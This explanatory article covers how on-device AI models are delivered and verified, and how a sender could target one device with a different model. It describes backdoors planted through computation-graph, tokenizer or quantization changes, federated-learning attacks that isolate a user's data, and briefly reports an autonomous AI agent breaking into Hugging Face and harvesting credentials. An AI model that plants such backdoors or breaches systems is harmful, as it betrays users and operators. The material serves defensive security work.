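# Verifiable distribution of AI models to devices: hashes, signatures and public logs against targeted delivery

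## How do AI models reach devices, and what is targeted delivery?

Verifiable distribution is a set of techniques for checking which AI model a device has received and whether other devices received the same one. When a phone requests a model by name, a company's server returns files, and the phone normally cannot check what the server sent to other devices. The techniques come from software security, where they already protect website certificates and open-source code.

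Many such models run on the user's own phone or computer instead of in a data center. They summarize recordings, suggest replies, translate, and flag likely scam messages. On Android, a system service named AICore runs Gemini Nano, Google's small model for phones. The main argument for running models on the device, as in Google's *About Android AICore*, is that personal data stays there. However, local processing doesn't guarantee which model is used, and the phone's owner usually takes that on trust.

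### What a model package contains

A model arrives on a device as a model package, which contains everything the device needs to run the model. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI and defenses against them, lists the parts as the structure of the network, its trained weights, the operators that do the arithmetic, a specification of inputs and outputs, and supporting files such as labels, vocabularies and tokenizers.

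The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they make up most of the package's bytes. The computation graph sets the order of the operations that use those numbers to turn an input into an output. A tokenizer splits text into the units the model works on, and a configuration holds settings such as the expected shape of the input. Some packages also include an adapter, a small extra set of weights that specializes a general model for one task.

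A check that identifies a model has to cover all of these parts. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, cite research on backdoors (hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model) that rely solely on changes to the network's architecture. An attacker could edit the file that defines the architecture without changing any weights, and comparing only the weights would not reveal the edit.

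Adapters can be delivered separately from the base model. Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when the browser starts and for new adapters every day, and it can add a new adapter to an existing base model, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Two laptops with the same base model can therefore run different packages. Apple no longer supports adapters from outside developers as of version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply to alex_und3r in *Adapter Problem*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. Those developers can still deliver whole models of their own.

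### The usual delivery routes

Some models come inside the operating system image, the large file that installs or updates the whole system, so they change only when the system does. Apple ships some of its models this way and delivers others as separate downloads (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, 2026).

Other models come inside an app. Developers using ML Kit, Google's toolkit for adding machine learning to apps, can build a model into the app. Google notes that the feature that uses it then works immediately and offline, but that the model changes only when the developer updates the app. Developers can also put models of up to 1.5 gigabytes each into "AI packs", which Google's app store delivers with the app, shortly after it, or when the app first needs them.

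The vendor can also send the model on demand, as Chrome does with Gemini Nano. The first time a web page calls one of the browser's AI functions, Chrome runs a short graphics test to estimate how powerful the machine is, then downloads a larger or smaller version, or none if the machine is too weak. Chrome later downloads each update in full in the background and switches to the new model without a pause. Users can look up the installed version on an internal page of the browser, but few people would know to go there. In a forum exchange between Ellis and Steiner (2025), Steiner explained that users will not know when an update has happened, and that Chrome deliberately hides the version from the scripts on web pages.

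The last common route is a public model hub, a website where anyone can publish or download models. Meiklejohn and colleagues name two, Hugging Face and Kaggle. Hubs attach version numbers and descriptive "model cards" to the models they host, but users have to take that information on trust, because nothing prevents a publisher from lying.

These routes differ in how easily a sender can single out one recipient. Many people, including security researchers, download and inspect the same operating system image. In an on-demand download, each device makes a separate request to a server, which can return a different file each time.

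### One phone in a million

Suppose a vendor releases "assistant model 4.1" and a million phones request it. The server sends the same files to all but one. That phone belongs to a person somebody has singled out, and it receives a package with the same name, version number and size but different weights. The package installs and runs normally, and the owner sees "4.1" in the settings, like everyone else.

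Targeted delivery means sending a chosen person or group a different model from the one that others receive under the same name and version. It works because the sender attaches the name and version number, and these labels don't show what bytes the model contains.

Attackers have already done this with ordinary software. From June 2025, intruders who had broken into the hosting provider of Notepad++, a popular text editor, diverted some of the editor's update requests to their own servers. The developer said the diversion was limited to "certain targeted users", in a statement quoted in BetaNews' *Notepad++ reveals its updater was hijacked by state-sponsored hackers* (2026). When the security researcher Kevin Beaumont spoke up in early December, about six months after the attack began, he knew of three affected organizations, and he placed the targets among telecommunications and financial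 firms in East Asia, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* (2026). The attack was easy because the updater did not verify the file it downloaded before version 8.8.9. The attackers lost control of the server on September 2, but stolen credentials let them keep redirecting traffic until December 2, according to The Hacker News' *Notepad++ Official Update Mechanism Hijacked to Deliver Malware to Select Users* (2026).

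In the ShadowHammer campaign of 2018, hackers compromised the update system of the computer maker ASUS. They sent malicious updates to potentially hundreds of thousands of machines, although they seemed interested in only a few hundred, according to The Record's *popular text editor hijacked by suspected state sponsored hackers*. This falls just outside targeted delivery because the hackers distributed the updates broadly, so two recipients who compared their files would have had no reason to expect a difference.

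In the other case, the tampering was brief. Between April and July 2026, hackers repeatedly altered files on the update servers of AOMEI, a maker of backup software, for minutes at a time. Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, report that Google's researchers had never seen such short bursts of tampering in a supply-chain attack, and that the bursts evaded checks made at a single moment. Anyone who downloaded the software an hour later got a clean copy. Similarly, an inspector who downloads model 4.1 once and finds nothing wrong can't rule out tampering with other downloads.

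### Ordinary variation

The picture of 999,999 identical packages is too tidy. Vendors send different files to different people all the time, for good reasons.

Devices can receive different AI models depending on language and hardware. Google's ML Kit can recognize handwriting in more than 300 languages, but it downloads models only for the languages an app requests. With Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, a developer can group phones by memory, chip or exact phone model and give each group its own version of an AI model. The build process removes the group's label from the folder name, so the app finds its model under the same path whichever version the phone received.

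Staged rollouts and A/B tests also lead to different models on different devices. In a staged rollout, a vendor gives an update to a small share of users first and then to more if nothing breaks, so for a while users run different versions. AICore keeps both the old and the new model on a phone for up to three days, in case the new one fails. In an A/B test, a vendor gives two models to two sets of users and compares the results. Google's *A/B test two versions of a model* gives the example of a plant-recognition app. The developer uses a remote setting to choose which model each copy of the app loads, and moves some users from "plant_labeler_v1" to "plant_labeler_v2" without updating the app. Users don't see either model's name.

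Suppose assistant model 4.1 is packaged for five chip versions, forty languages and two test groups. That makes 400 legitimate packages under one name, each on an average of 2,500 phones. If the owner of the targeted phone compares files with a friend, the files will probably differ, but this isn't evidence of targeting because legitimate packages also differ from one another. Identifying the 401st package as illegitimate would require a complete list of the other 400, which the vendor has but outsiders usually do not.

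The same delivery system could support both ordinary variation and targeted delivery, since a system that can assign models to user groups could, in principle, serve a group of one. The two practices differ in the rule for choosing which model a device receives. Ordinary variation uses a trait that many devices share, or a random draw, and a vendor could usually publish every variant without defeating its purpose. Targeted delivery depends on who the recipient is, and it works best when nobody else sees the file.

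To target a phone, a sender also has to recognize its request, which some systems make harder. According to Google, AICore has no direct internet access, and its model downloads go through Private Compute Services, a separate component with published source code. Google's *Introducing Android's Private Compute Services* (2021) describes how this component strips identifying information from requests. If a server cannot distinguish one Pixel phone from another, it cannot easily target one of them. However, traits such as chip type may remain visible because each phone needs the right model variant, and a rare combination of traits can greatly reduce the number of phones that a request could have come from. The protection also covers only downloads that go through Private Compute Services.

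### Who could send it

The sender may not be the vendor. A thief who steals the vendor's signing key, the secret value the vendor uses to approve its releases, can approve his own package but still has to get it onto the phone. Stolen account credentials give a similar power on hubs. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload malicious models under other people's names.

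An attacker who compromises a hub or download server is in the opposite position, because he controls what each visitor receives but may lack the vendor's key. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into several of its internal clusters and harvested credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring, but it was the company's own early finding, and the investigation was still open.

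An insider, meaning an employee or contractor, may have access to both the key and the server. Meiklejohn and colleagues judge that a malicious insider could easily upload a new version of a model. They also mention that the Chinese technology company ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run, which is an earlier stage of production.

The vendor has every power on this list without having to steal anything. It can use them by choice or under a secret legal order that compels it to deliver a particular file to a particular person and forbids it to tell anyone. In either case, the package looks exactly like a normal release on the phone.

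### Hashes, signatures and public logs

Three tools do most of the work against these senders.

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters, and in practice the result changes if any bit of the file changes. Two people with model packages of several gigabytes can compare them by reading 64 characters over the phone. A device acting alone needs a trustworthy hash to compare against, because a server that sends it a different package can also send that package's hash. The Notepad++ attackers did something close to this when they served a false version of the small file the updater reads to find its download.

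A signature is a value made with a private key to show that the keyholder approved a given hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. The vendor and the key thief can both produce a signature, but the intruder on the download server cannot do so without the private key.

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but cannot otherwise change without detection. Here, each entry is the hash of a released file. The idea spread after hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites, in 2011. Certificate Transparency, the system that followed, lets website owners check the log for certificates that nobody should have issued, but it does not guarantee that a logged certificate is good. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose logging models in the same way, so that users can be sure of seeing "the same version as everyone else". Their design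 protects against tampered releases only if publishers check the log for entries they did not intend. Google already keeps public logs for some Android software.

A hash can show whether a file is intact, a signature can show who approved it, and a public log can help show whether everyone got the same file. People often confuse these checks.

Suppose that the vendor itself made the odd package for that one phone in a million. The file's hash matches the value the vendor supplied, and its signature is valid because the vendor approved it. Both checks pass even though no other phone has this model, because neither compares the file with those on the other 999,999 phones. If the phone also refuses any package whose hash is missing from a public log, the vendor has to publish the odd hash there or abandon the attempt. Whether anyone then notices depends on how the log describes its entries.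 If model 4.1 has 400 legitimate variants, observers could mistake an unexplained 401st for another language version.

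## What can a sender gain by giving one person a different model?

The best-studied gain is access to a person's private data. The evidence comes from federated learning, a way of training one model on many people's phones without collecting their data. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can learn about one participant by sending different models to different participants. There is much less evidence for other harms, such as an assistant that slants its answers for one user.

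### How phones train a shared model

Federated learning runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its own data and returns an update describing how the weights changed. The server averages the updates to improve the model, then starts the next round. *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Google has used this method for next-word prediction on Android, and that Apple has used it for features on iPhones.

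*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) gives typical numbers from a survey of deployments. Between 100,000 and 10 million devices take part overall, 50 to 5,000 train in any one round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. Every round begins with a model delivery, so a dishonest server has hundreds or thousands of chances to send somebody a different model.

The messages or photos stay on the phone, but the update depends on them and can reveal them. In a gradient inversion attack, the server starts with a guess at the phone's data and computes the update that this guess would produce. It then adjusts the guess until the computed update resembles the real one. If this works, the final guess looks like the original photo.

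Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol meant to prevent this by showing the server only the sum of all the updates. In the usual design, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. Each masked update looks like noise to the server, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

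Pasquini and colleagues explain that this should protect people in two ways. Adding many updates together obscures what any one of them contained, and if something sensitive still shows in the sum, the server can't tell whose phone it came from.

### Isolating one person's update

Pasquini and colleagues got around both protections without breaking any cryptography. Secure aggregation protects the updates on their way to the server, but the server chooses the model that each phone trains, and that model partly determines the update. In their method, which they call model inconsistency, the server gives participants different versions of the model in the same round.

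In gradient suppression, the simpler of the two attacks, the server sends the genuine model to the target and an altered model to everyone else. The altered model always produces an update of zero. This is possible because many neural networks contain units that output zero unless their input is positive. The server can choose weights that keep these units at zero whatever the data, so training has nothing to adjust. If 1,000 phones take part, 999 return zeros. Secure aggregation correctly adds up all 1,000 updates, and the sum is the target's update.

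A larger group offers no extra protection, because the other members' contributions still add up to zero. The attack takes one round per target, and the server can then return to honest training. The server can recognize a particular person by network address or pick someone at random. Stripping identifying details from download requests, as Android's Private Compute Services does, would make it harder to single out a known person but wouldn't stop a random pick.

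In gradient suppression, the target receives the genuine model and everyone else receives an altered one, the reverse of the assistant model 4.1 example. The target's model would match a published hash and she would still lose her privacy, so her protection depends on other people's phones checking their models.

Those phones could notice the attack fairly easily, because normal training almost never produces an all-zero update. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a phone leave the round when it sees one. Too few participants would then remain for the server to unmask the sum.

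### A harder attack to notice

The researchers' other attack, the canary gradient, leaves almost no trace. It lets the server answer one yes-or-no question about the target's data, such as whether it includes a particular photo. The server prepares the target's model so that a few chosen weights receive an update only if the photo is in the batch, the set of examples that the phone trains on in one step. The other participants get a nearly genuine model in which those weights never receive an update, so any nonzero value at those positions in the sum must come from the target.

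Pasquini and colleagues tested this on ResNet20, a small image-recognition network, using two weights that made up about 0.0007% of the total. They paired three public image collections (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and TinyImagenet) in six combinations, with one collection standing for the user's private photos and another for the attacker's practice material. They tested each combination with 50 different target pictures, checking every batch first without the target picture and then with it. They also replaced batch normalization, a common component of the network, because it would have made the attack trivial.

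The signal appeared every time the picture was present. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 pictures and stayed above 96% in the worst configuration.

These figures overstate how reliable the attack would be in practice. Half of the tests contained the picture and the attack never missed it, so 99% accuracy means a false alarm in about 2% of the batches without it. If only one target in 1,000 has the photo, the server would get about 20 false alarms for each correct one. False alarms are still informative, because similar pictures cause them. The server needs a copy of the photo first, so this version of the attack can confirm a suspicion about someone but can't uncover unknown files. The researchers note that a server could instead train the detector to respond to a broader property, such as red cars.

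### What later studies add

Attacks by dishonest servers have improved since 2021. *ARES* (2026) reports an attack that recovers training data from realistically large batches without changing the network's architecture. Earlier methods often needed such a change, which a phone could check for. Research in this area still normally assumes the weakness that the 2021 attacks used. In *No More Guessing* (2026), for example, phones trust the server and train whatever weights they receive without verifying them.

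An altered model can expose data even when everyone gets the same one. The attack in *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) could recover all the participants' data over enough rounds despite secure aggregation, but it would not necessarily reveal which person each item came from. The specific gain from targeting is that giving different people different models can supply that link. According to *Cutting Through Privacy*, the only known robust defense is for each phone to add random noise to its update, which makes the trained model less useful. Pasquini and colleagues point out that even with this noise, whatever the server can still read from an isolated update belongs to a known person.

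However, an isolated update may reveal less than the early work suggested. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested whether a server that sends the correct model can rebuild pictures from the updates. They used modern image-classification and object-detection networks and concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" in configurations tuned for performance, even when a phone trains on a single picture. A server that uses gradient suppression but sends the target the genuine model could therefore isolate that person's update and still be unable to rebuild a picture from it.

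This doesn't settle the question, though. Valadi and colleagues exclude servers that alter the model, partly because they expect that participants can detect the alteration. In the 2021 attack, the server could also send the target a model crafted to leak more. The canary attack doesn't need to reconstruct anything. The newer results cover only images, so they are weak evidence about typed text or medical records.

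Participants are also less certain to detect an altered model when the server can choose when to send it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) considers a server that alters the target's model only in particular rounds. A participant who inspected the model in any other round would find the genuine one, as with the brief tampering at AOMEI.

The possibility of leakage has affected one real project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority had not found an attack, but it concluded that the weights each provider trained might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract. Valadi and colleagues report that the project went no further, but that Swedish regulators have since become more favorable to federated learning.

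### Masks that cancel only for the same model

The most direct defense is for the phones to compare models. Pasquini and colleagues describe a scheme in which each phone signs the hash of the model it received and sends the signed hash to the others. This needs an extra round of messages, which is a drawback when phones often go offline. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) proposes instead that several intermediate servers pass along a short authentication code for the model. A user who receives differing codes stops taking part.

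Ma and colleagues describe a defense that needs no extra messages, building on an idea in the 2021 paper. Each pair of phones already uses a shared secret to generate its masks, and the phones now mix in a hash of the model:

mask = PRG(shared secret || Hash(M))

M is the model that the phone received, and the two vertical bars join the secret and the hash into one string. PRG is a pseudorandom generator, a function that turns a short input into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same input always gives the same series, and a different input gives an unrelated one. Two phones with the same model therefore compute the same mask, which cancels in the sum. If their models differ, their masks differ too, and noise remains.

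Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe take part and each update is a single number. Their true updates are 4, 7 and 5, so the sum is 16. In each pair, the person whose name comes first alphabetically adds the mask and the other subtracts it. With the genuine model, the mask is 31 for Ana and Ben, 58 for Ana and Chloe, and 12 for Ben and Chloe.

Now suppose the server tries to recover Ana's update. It sends her the genuine model and sends Ben and Chloe an altered one that makes their updates zero. With hash-bound masks, Ben and Chloe compute new masks from the altered model: 77 for Ana and Ben, 26 for Ana and Chloe, and 45 for Ben and Chloe. Ana still uses 31 and 58.

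| What the server receives | Same model for all | Altered model, ordinary masks | Altered model, hash-bound masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 + 31 + 58 = 93 | 4 + 31 + 58 = 93 | 4 + 31 + 58 = 93 |
| Ben | 7 − 31 + 12 = −12 | 0 − 31 + 12 = −19 | 0 − 77 + 45 = −32 |
| Chloe | 5 − 58 − 12 = −65 | 0 − 58 − 12 = −70 | 0 − 26 − 45 = −71 |
| Sum | 16 | 4 | −10 |

With ordinary masks the attack succeeds, and the server reads Ana's update, 4, from the sum. With hash-bound masks it gets −10, which is Ana's 4 plus the differences between masks that the server doesn't know, so it can't recover the 4. The same thing happens if only Chloe gets an altered model, because the two masks that involve her don't cancel, though the one between Ana and Ben still does. Real masks are far larger than these and cover every number in the update.

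### Costs and limits of the defense

Ma and colleagues say the defense works in their system "without incurring any overhead". The phone has to hash the model, but it already has the file, and hashing takes little computation compared with training.

The defense depends on the rest of the protocol. Phones often drop out, so the server needs help to remove the masks of phones that have left. In *Flamingo*, a small, randomly chosen group of phones provides this help after checking that enough participants are still online. Without this check, the server could claim that everyone except Ana had left.

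The phones also need a trustworthy directory of one another's public keys. Without one, the server could surround Ana with invented participants whose secrets it knows, and then subtract their masks. Ma and colleagues suggest a key transparency log, a public log of people's keys, as one such directory. Protection against targeted models can therefore depend on a public log even when the models are not logged.

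The defense hides the sum from the server, but it doesn't identify who caused the mismatch. Ben's and Chloe's phones could notice that their own updates are zero, but the mismatched masks don't alert anyone, because only the server sees the −10. In a canary attack, where the updates look normal, no participant would learn that the models differed or which phone had the odd one, and there would be no evidence to show a journalist or a regulator. A dishonest server loses one round of training and can try something else in the next. An honest server could get the same useless result if one phone had a damaged or outdated copy of the model, and it couldn't tell from the sum which phone was responsible.

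Comparing models also fails when participants are supposed to have different ones. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*. In personalized training, people get models suited to them, and in asynchronous training, phones work on different versions at the same time. The 400 legitimate variants pose the same problem. Comparison also can't detect an altered model that the server sends to everyone.

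Suimon and colleagues propose a protocol that, without comparing models, reveals a position in the sum only if enough phones contributed a nonzero value there. This should defeat gradient suppression, because only the target contributes anything. However, the server learns which positions each phone changed, which is what the attacker is looking for in a canary attack. The researchers acknowledge that they don't protect against such inferences.

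To keep the server's model secret, Sun and colleagues designed their system so that users help train the model without ever seeing its weights. A phone can't hash a model it doesn't have in readable form, so a design like this needs some other way to establish that everyone worked on the same weights.

### Harms with less evidence

All of this relies on phones sending updates back. Assistant model 4.1 in the earlier example runs on the phone but sends no updates back, so a sender would have to gain from what the model does there. The evidence that a sender can gain this way is much weaker.

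A sender could plausibly gain by weakening one person's content filter. The vendor of a model that flags scam messages controls, through training and settings, how readily it warns the user. A sender with the same control could give one person a filter that misses a certain kind of message, then send that person a scam of that kind. The victim would probably assume the missed warning was an ordinary mistake. None of the experiments described above tested this, and the scam would still have to fool the victim.

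A sender could plausibly build a slanted assistant, since further training can change which facts a model includes in a summary or which replies it suggests. It is conjecture, however, that occasional slanted summaries would change what one person believes or does. The sender would also have trouble finding out whether the slant had worked, because a model that runs entirely on the phone sends back no record of the conversations.

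The idea of a model that reports on its user has the most support, but only in federated learning. In the canary attack, which has been demonstrated in the laboratory, the altered model causes the phone to send a signal about the user's data, and the training system delivers it to the server. An ordinary assistant has no such channel, because model weights cannot open a network connection by themselves. Android's AICore has no direct internet access either. To get information out, the model would have to hide it in something that other software transmits, such as a suggested reply that the user sends or a web request that the assistant is allowed to make. Reporting of this kind by a phone assistant remains conjecture, and the risk depends heavily on what the surrounding app lets the model do.

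A sender who controls the app can do most of these things more simply by changing the app's code. A targeted model becomes more attractive when outsiders inspect the code more closely than the model files.

None of these studies reports a real case of someone delivering a different AI model to a chosen person. Pasquini and colleagues ran their experiments on public image collections. The closest real cases are attacks on ordinary software, such as the diverted Notepad++ updates. The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that nobody has done the same with a model. Even the Notepad++ attack took months to come to light, and a model that occasionally misses a warning would give its victim much less reason to investigate.

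## What do a hash and a signature prove about a model?

A matching hash proves that two packages contain the same bytes, and a valid signature proves that whoever controlled a certain key or account approved those bytes. Even these limited proofs require care with AI models, because a model is usually a folder of files, some very large, and third parties often convert it before users run it.

### From a folder of files to one hash

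The usual method starts with a manifest, a list of every file in the package with its path (its folder and file name) and its hash. Suppose assistant model 4.1 has six files:

| Path | Hash (first 8 of 64 characters) |
|---|---|
| adapters/adult.bin | 7be0415c |
| adapters/child.bin | c92d8f10 |
| config.json | 03fa66b1 |
| graph.bin | e85517d9 |
| tokenizer.json | 4c70a2ee |
| weights.bin | 91b3c04f |

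Hashing the text of this list gives a single value for the whole package. If one bit of the tokenizer changes, its hash changes, which changes the list and therefore the final value. To check a package, a device hashes each file and compares the results with the list. It should also reject any file that isn't on the list, because an app might otherwise load an extra adapter that nobody approved.

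The manifest has to include each file's path as well as its hash. Suppose it held only the six hashes, and an attacker swapped the contents of the two adapter files. The six hashes would still match, but a phone set up for a child would load the adult adapter. With paths in the manifest, the swap changes two lines and the check fails.

The order of the list matters because two honest people who list the same files in different orders would get different final values. The software that Meiklejohn and colleagues built avoids this by processing files in alphabetical order of their full paths.

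A dishonest vendor might look for a collision, which is a pair of different packages with the same hash, so that one published value would cover both. Nobody has found a collision for SHA-256, and the best general method would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

### Hashing very large files

SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, and each step needs the result of the step before. A computer with 100 processor cores therefore can't hash a single file any faster than a computer with one. Meiklejohn and colleagues get around this by cutting a large file into chunks, hashing the chunks at the same time, and then hashing the list of results:

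H(H(C1) || H(C2) || ... || H(Cn))

H is the hash function, C1 to Cn are the chunks, and the vertical bars again mean joining values into one string. The default chunk size is 1 gigabyte, so the software splits a 4.5-gigabyte weights file into four full chunks and one half-size chunk. Each chunk's hash is 32 bytes long. The software joins the five hashes into a 160-byte string and hashes that string to get the file's hash.

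Changing any chunk changes its hash and therefore the final value. Reordering the chunks also changes the final value. Some other constructions need an extra step to catch reordering. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system for checking models on graphics processors (GPUs), also uses a method that adds the blocks' hashes together. A sum is the same in any order, so an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing it. *Sentry* prevents this by attaching each block's position number to the block before hashing it.

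A file's chunked hash differs from its ordinary SHA-256 hash and changes with the chunk size. The publisher and the device have to use the same settings, or an untouched file will fail the check.

### How long the check takes

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the chunked method on large open models, averaging five runs on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. The speeds in the last column are their model sizes divided by their times.

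| Model | Size (GB) | Time to hash (seconds) | Speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14.0 | 0.88 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 1.05 | 29 |
| gemma-7b | 47.7 | 1.73 | 28 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 261.9 | 157 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1.2 |

The largest model is 76 times the size of Llama-3.1-8B but took about 1,850 times as long to check, or 32 minutes. The smaller models fit in the server's memory, where the operating system keeps copies of recently used files. The two largest don't fit, so the server had to read them from disk. The first check of Llama-3.1-8B after a restart, when nothing is in memory yet, would therefore probably take longer than the one second measured.

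Verifying the signature added only about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time, because the device can do it without contacting a server. Signing added roughly 0.4 to 0.9 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the public log to respond.

These figures are for servers, and a phone has fewer cores, less memory and runs much smaller models. If a phone's storage delivers 2 gigabytes per second, reading a 4-gigabyte model takes at least two seconds, whatever the hash function. That delay would be barely noticeable once after a download, but harder to accept every time somebody opens the assistant.

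Gan and Ghodsi tried to reduce the overhead of frequent checks for models that run on GPUs. Once the weights are in the GPU's own memory, their system hashes them there. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. For GPT2-XL, a language model that takes up 8.6 gigabytes, the version that used the least memory needed an extra 54 megabytes.

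Their largest speedup over an ordinary processor, 269 times, was for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a hash function that the processor handled slowly. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same graphics card ranged from 1.1 to 30 times, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. The processor was also running software that hashes a file from start to finish on one core, and the gap would have been smaller if it had used the chunked method. The largest model they tested was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion weights, and the system works only on NVIDIA's GPUs, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on phones.

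The GPU method also checks only the weights it finds in memory. A device would have to check the tokenizer and the configuration separately.

### Why the weights are not enough

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring showed in *ShadowLogic* (2025) that language models, too, can be backdoored without changing their learned weights, by editing the computation graph.

Changes to the smaller files can also affect what the user sees. The tokenizer turns the model's output back into text, so if somebody swaps its entries for "safe" and "unsafe", the same weights can produce the opposite warning. Changing a threshold in the configuration could make a scam filter miss most scams. Both files are tiny compared with the weights, so hashing them takes almost no time.

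*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign only some parts of a release, such as the weights or the packaged program. They leave settings unsigned, including the templates that wrap a user's input, and treat them as code that people may edit later. The attack in the paper works through those unsigned files. Signing the whole bundle and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but open model hubs rarely do this, according to the paper.

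### From a hash to a signature

The publisher's software signs a package by combining the manifest's hash with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the public key. Keeping the private key safe is harder than signing or checking.

With a long-lived key, the publisher creates one key pair and uses it for years. This works well for a phone maker, which can build the public key into the operating system and keep the private key in special hardware. It works less well for thousands of small publishers on a model hub, who have to store the private key safely, replace it if somebody steals it, and get the right public key to every user. A thief can keep signing until the publisher notices the theft and every user learns to reject the key.

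Experience with ordinary software suggests that many people won't sign models unless they have to. The Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software, used to let developers attach signatures made with long-lived keys. Few did, and a significant share of their signatures couldn't be verified, so the index dropped the feature in 2023. Maven Central, a similar collection for Java, has signatures because it refuses packages without them.

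Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the need to look after a key. Meiklejohn and colleagues apply it to models as follows:

1. The publisher logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. The provider returns an identity token, a signed statement that this person controls, for example, the address releases@vendor.example.
2. The signing software creates a new key pair for this one occasion. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and proves that it holds the matching private key.
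3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that connects the public key to the address. The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the model's hash with the private key, which it can then throw away.
5. The software sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes showing that the entry is in the log.

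The publisher then ships a small file, called a bundle, with the model. It contains the signature, the certificate and the log's proof, so a device can check the model offline. The bundle must also show when the publisher signed the model, because the certificate will have expired long before most people download the model.

The person checking a model has to decide whose signature to accept. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both an expected identity and the provider that vouches for it. Without these, the check would be almost useless, since anyone with an account at an approved provider can get a valid Sigstore signature. Attackers have published models on Hugging Face under names that resemble those of well-known organizations. They could sign such a model with their own accounts, and software that checked only whether a signature existed would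 accept it.

Short-lived keys move the risk from the key to the publisher's account. A key stolen an hour after signing is useless because its certificate has expired, but a thief who steals the publisher's login can get a new certificate in the publisher's name. This leaves an entry in the public log, which the publisher will find only by looking for it.

### When the signed model is not the one people run

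Even a careful publisher may sign a file that few people use. Many open models are too large for a laptop or phone in their original form, so somebody quantizes them, storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The developer signs the full-precision weights, but someone else usually makes and uploads the smaller file. The two files have different hashes, so the developer's signature can't verify the smaller one.

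The person who made the smaller, quantized file could sign it too. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature shows where the file came from but not whether it is a faithful conversion. Someone who adds a backdoor during quantization can still validly sign the result. To rule this out, an outsider would have to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and get exactly the same bytes.

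Liu and Tsai tested how often an outsider could reproduce a converted model file from the original weights. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that offer models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and excluded two that had no model weights in that format. None of the remaining 198 recorded all the inputs an outsider would need. The original weights and the calibration data (statistics that guide the conversion) were available for up to 148, but none recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the conversion software.

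Quantizing the same model on different processors can produce different files. Quantization software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a short whole number for each weight. Multiplying the two gives approximately the original weight. The software tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. When two scales are almost equally good, this small difference in rounding can change which one the software keeps, and therefore which numbers it stores.

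In one test, Liu and Tsai converted the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux computer, using four quantization formats. The two computers produced different outputs for three of the formats, although nobody had tampered with anything. Turning off one compiler setting made the outputs match in all four. The setting had no detectable effect on quality in the one case where they measured it.

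The score of 0 out of 198 makes the problem look worse than it is, because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment and every repository would fail that part of the test unless its description supplied the details. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, and the published descriptions alone were enough for one. Once they supplied the compiler setting and the exact format of each part of the model, they could reproduce seven on a standard PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of the software, and they never found the settings that produced it.

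A phone vendor that quantizes its own model and signs the finished package avoids part of this problem, because its signature covers the bytes that the phone receives. Outsiders still can't tell whether the vendor converted the same original model for everybody.

### Who signs models in 2026

The tools for signing are ready, but few publishers seem to use them. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of their signing software in April 2025 through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out a standard format. One OMS signature covers a manifest of files, which can include weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't have to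 change the model.

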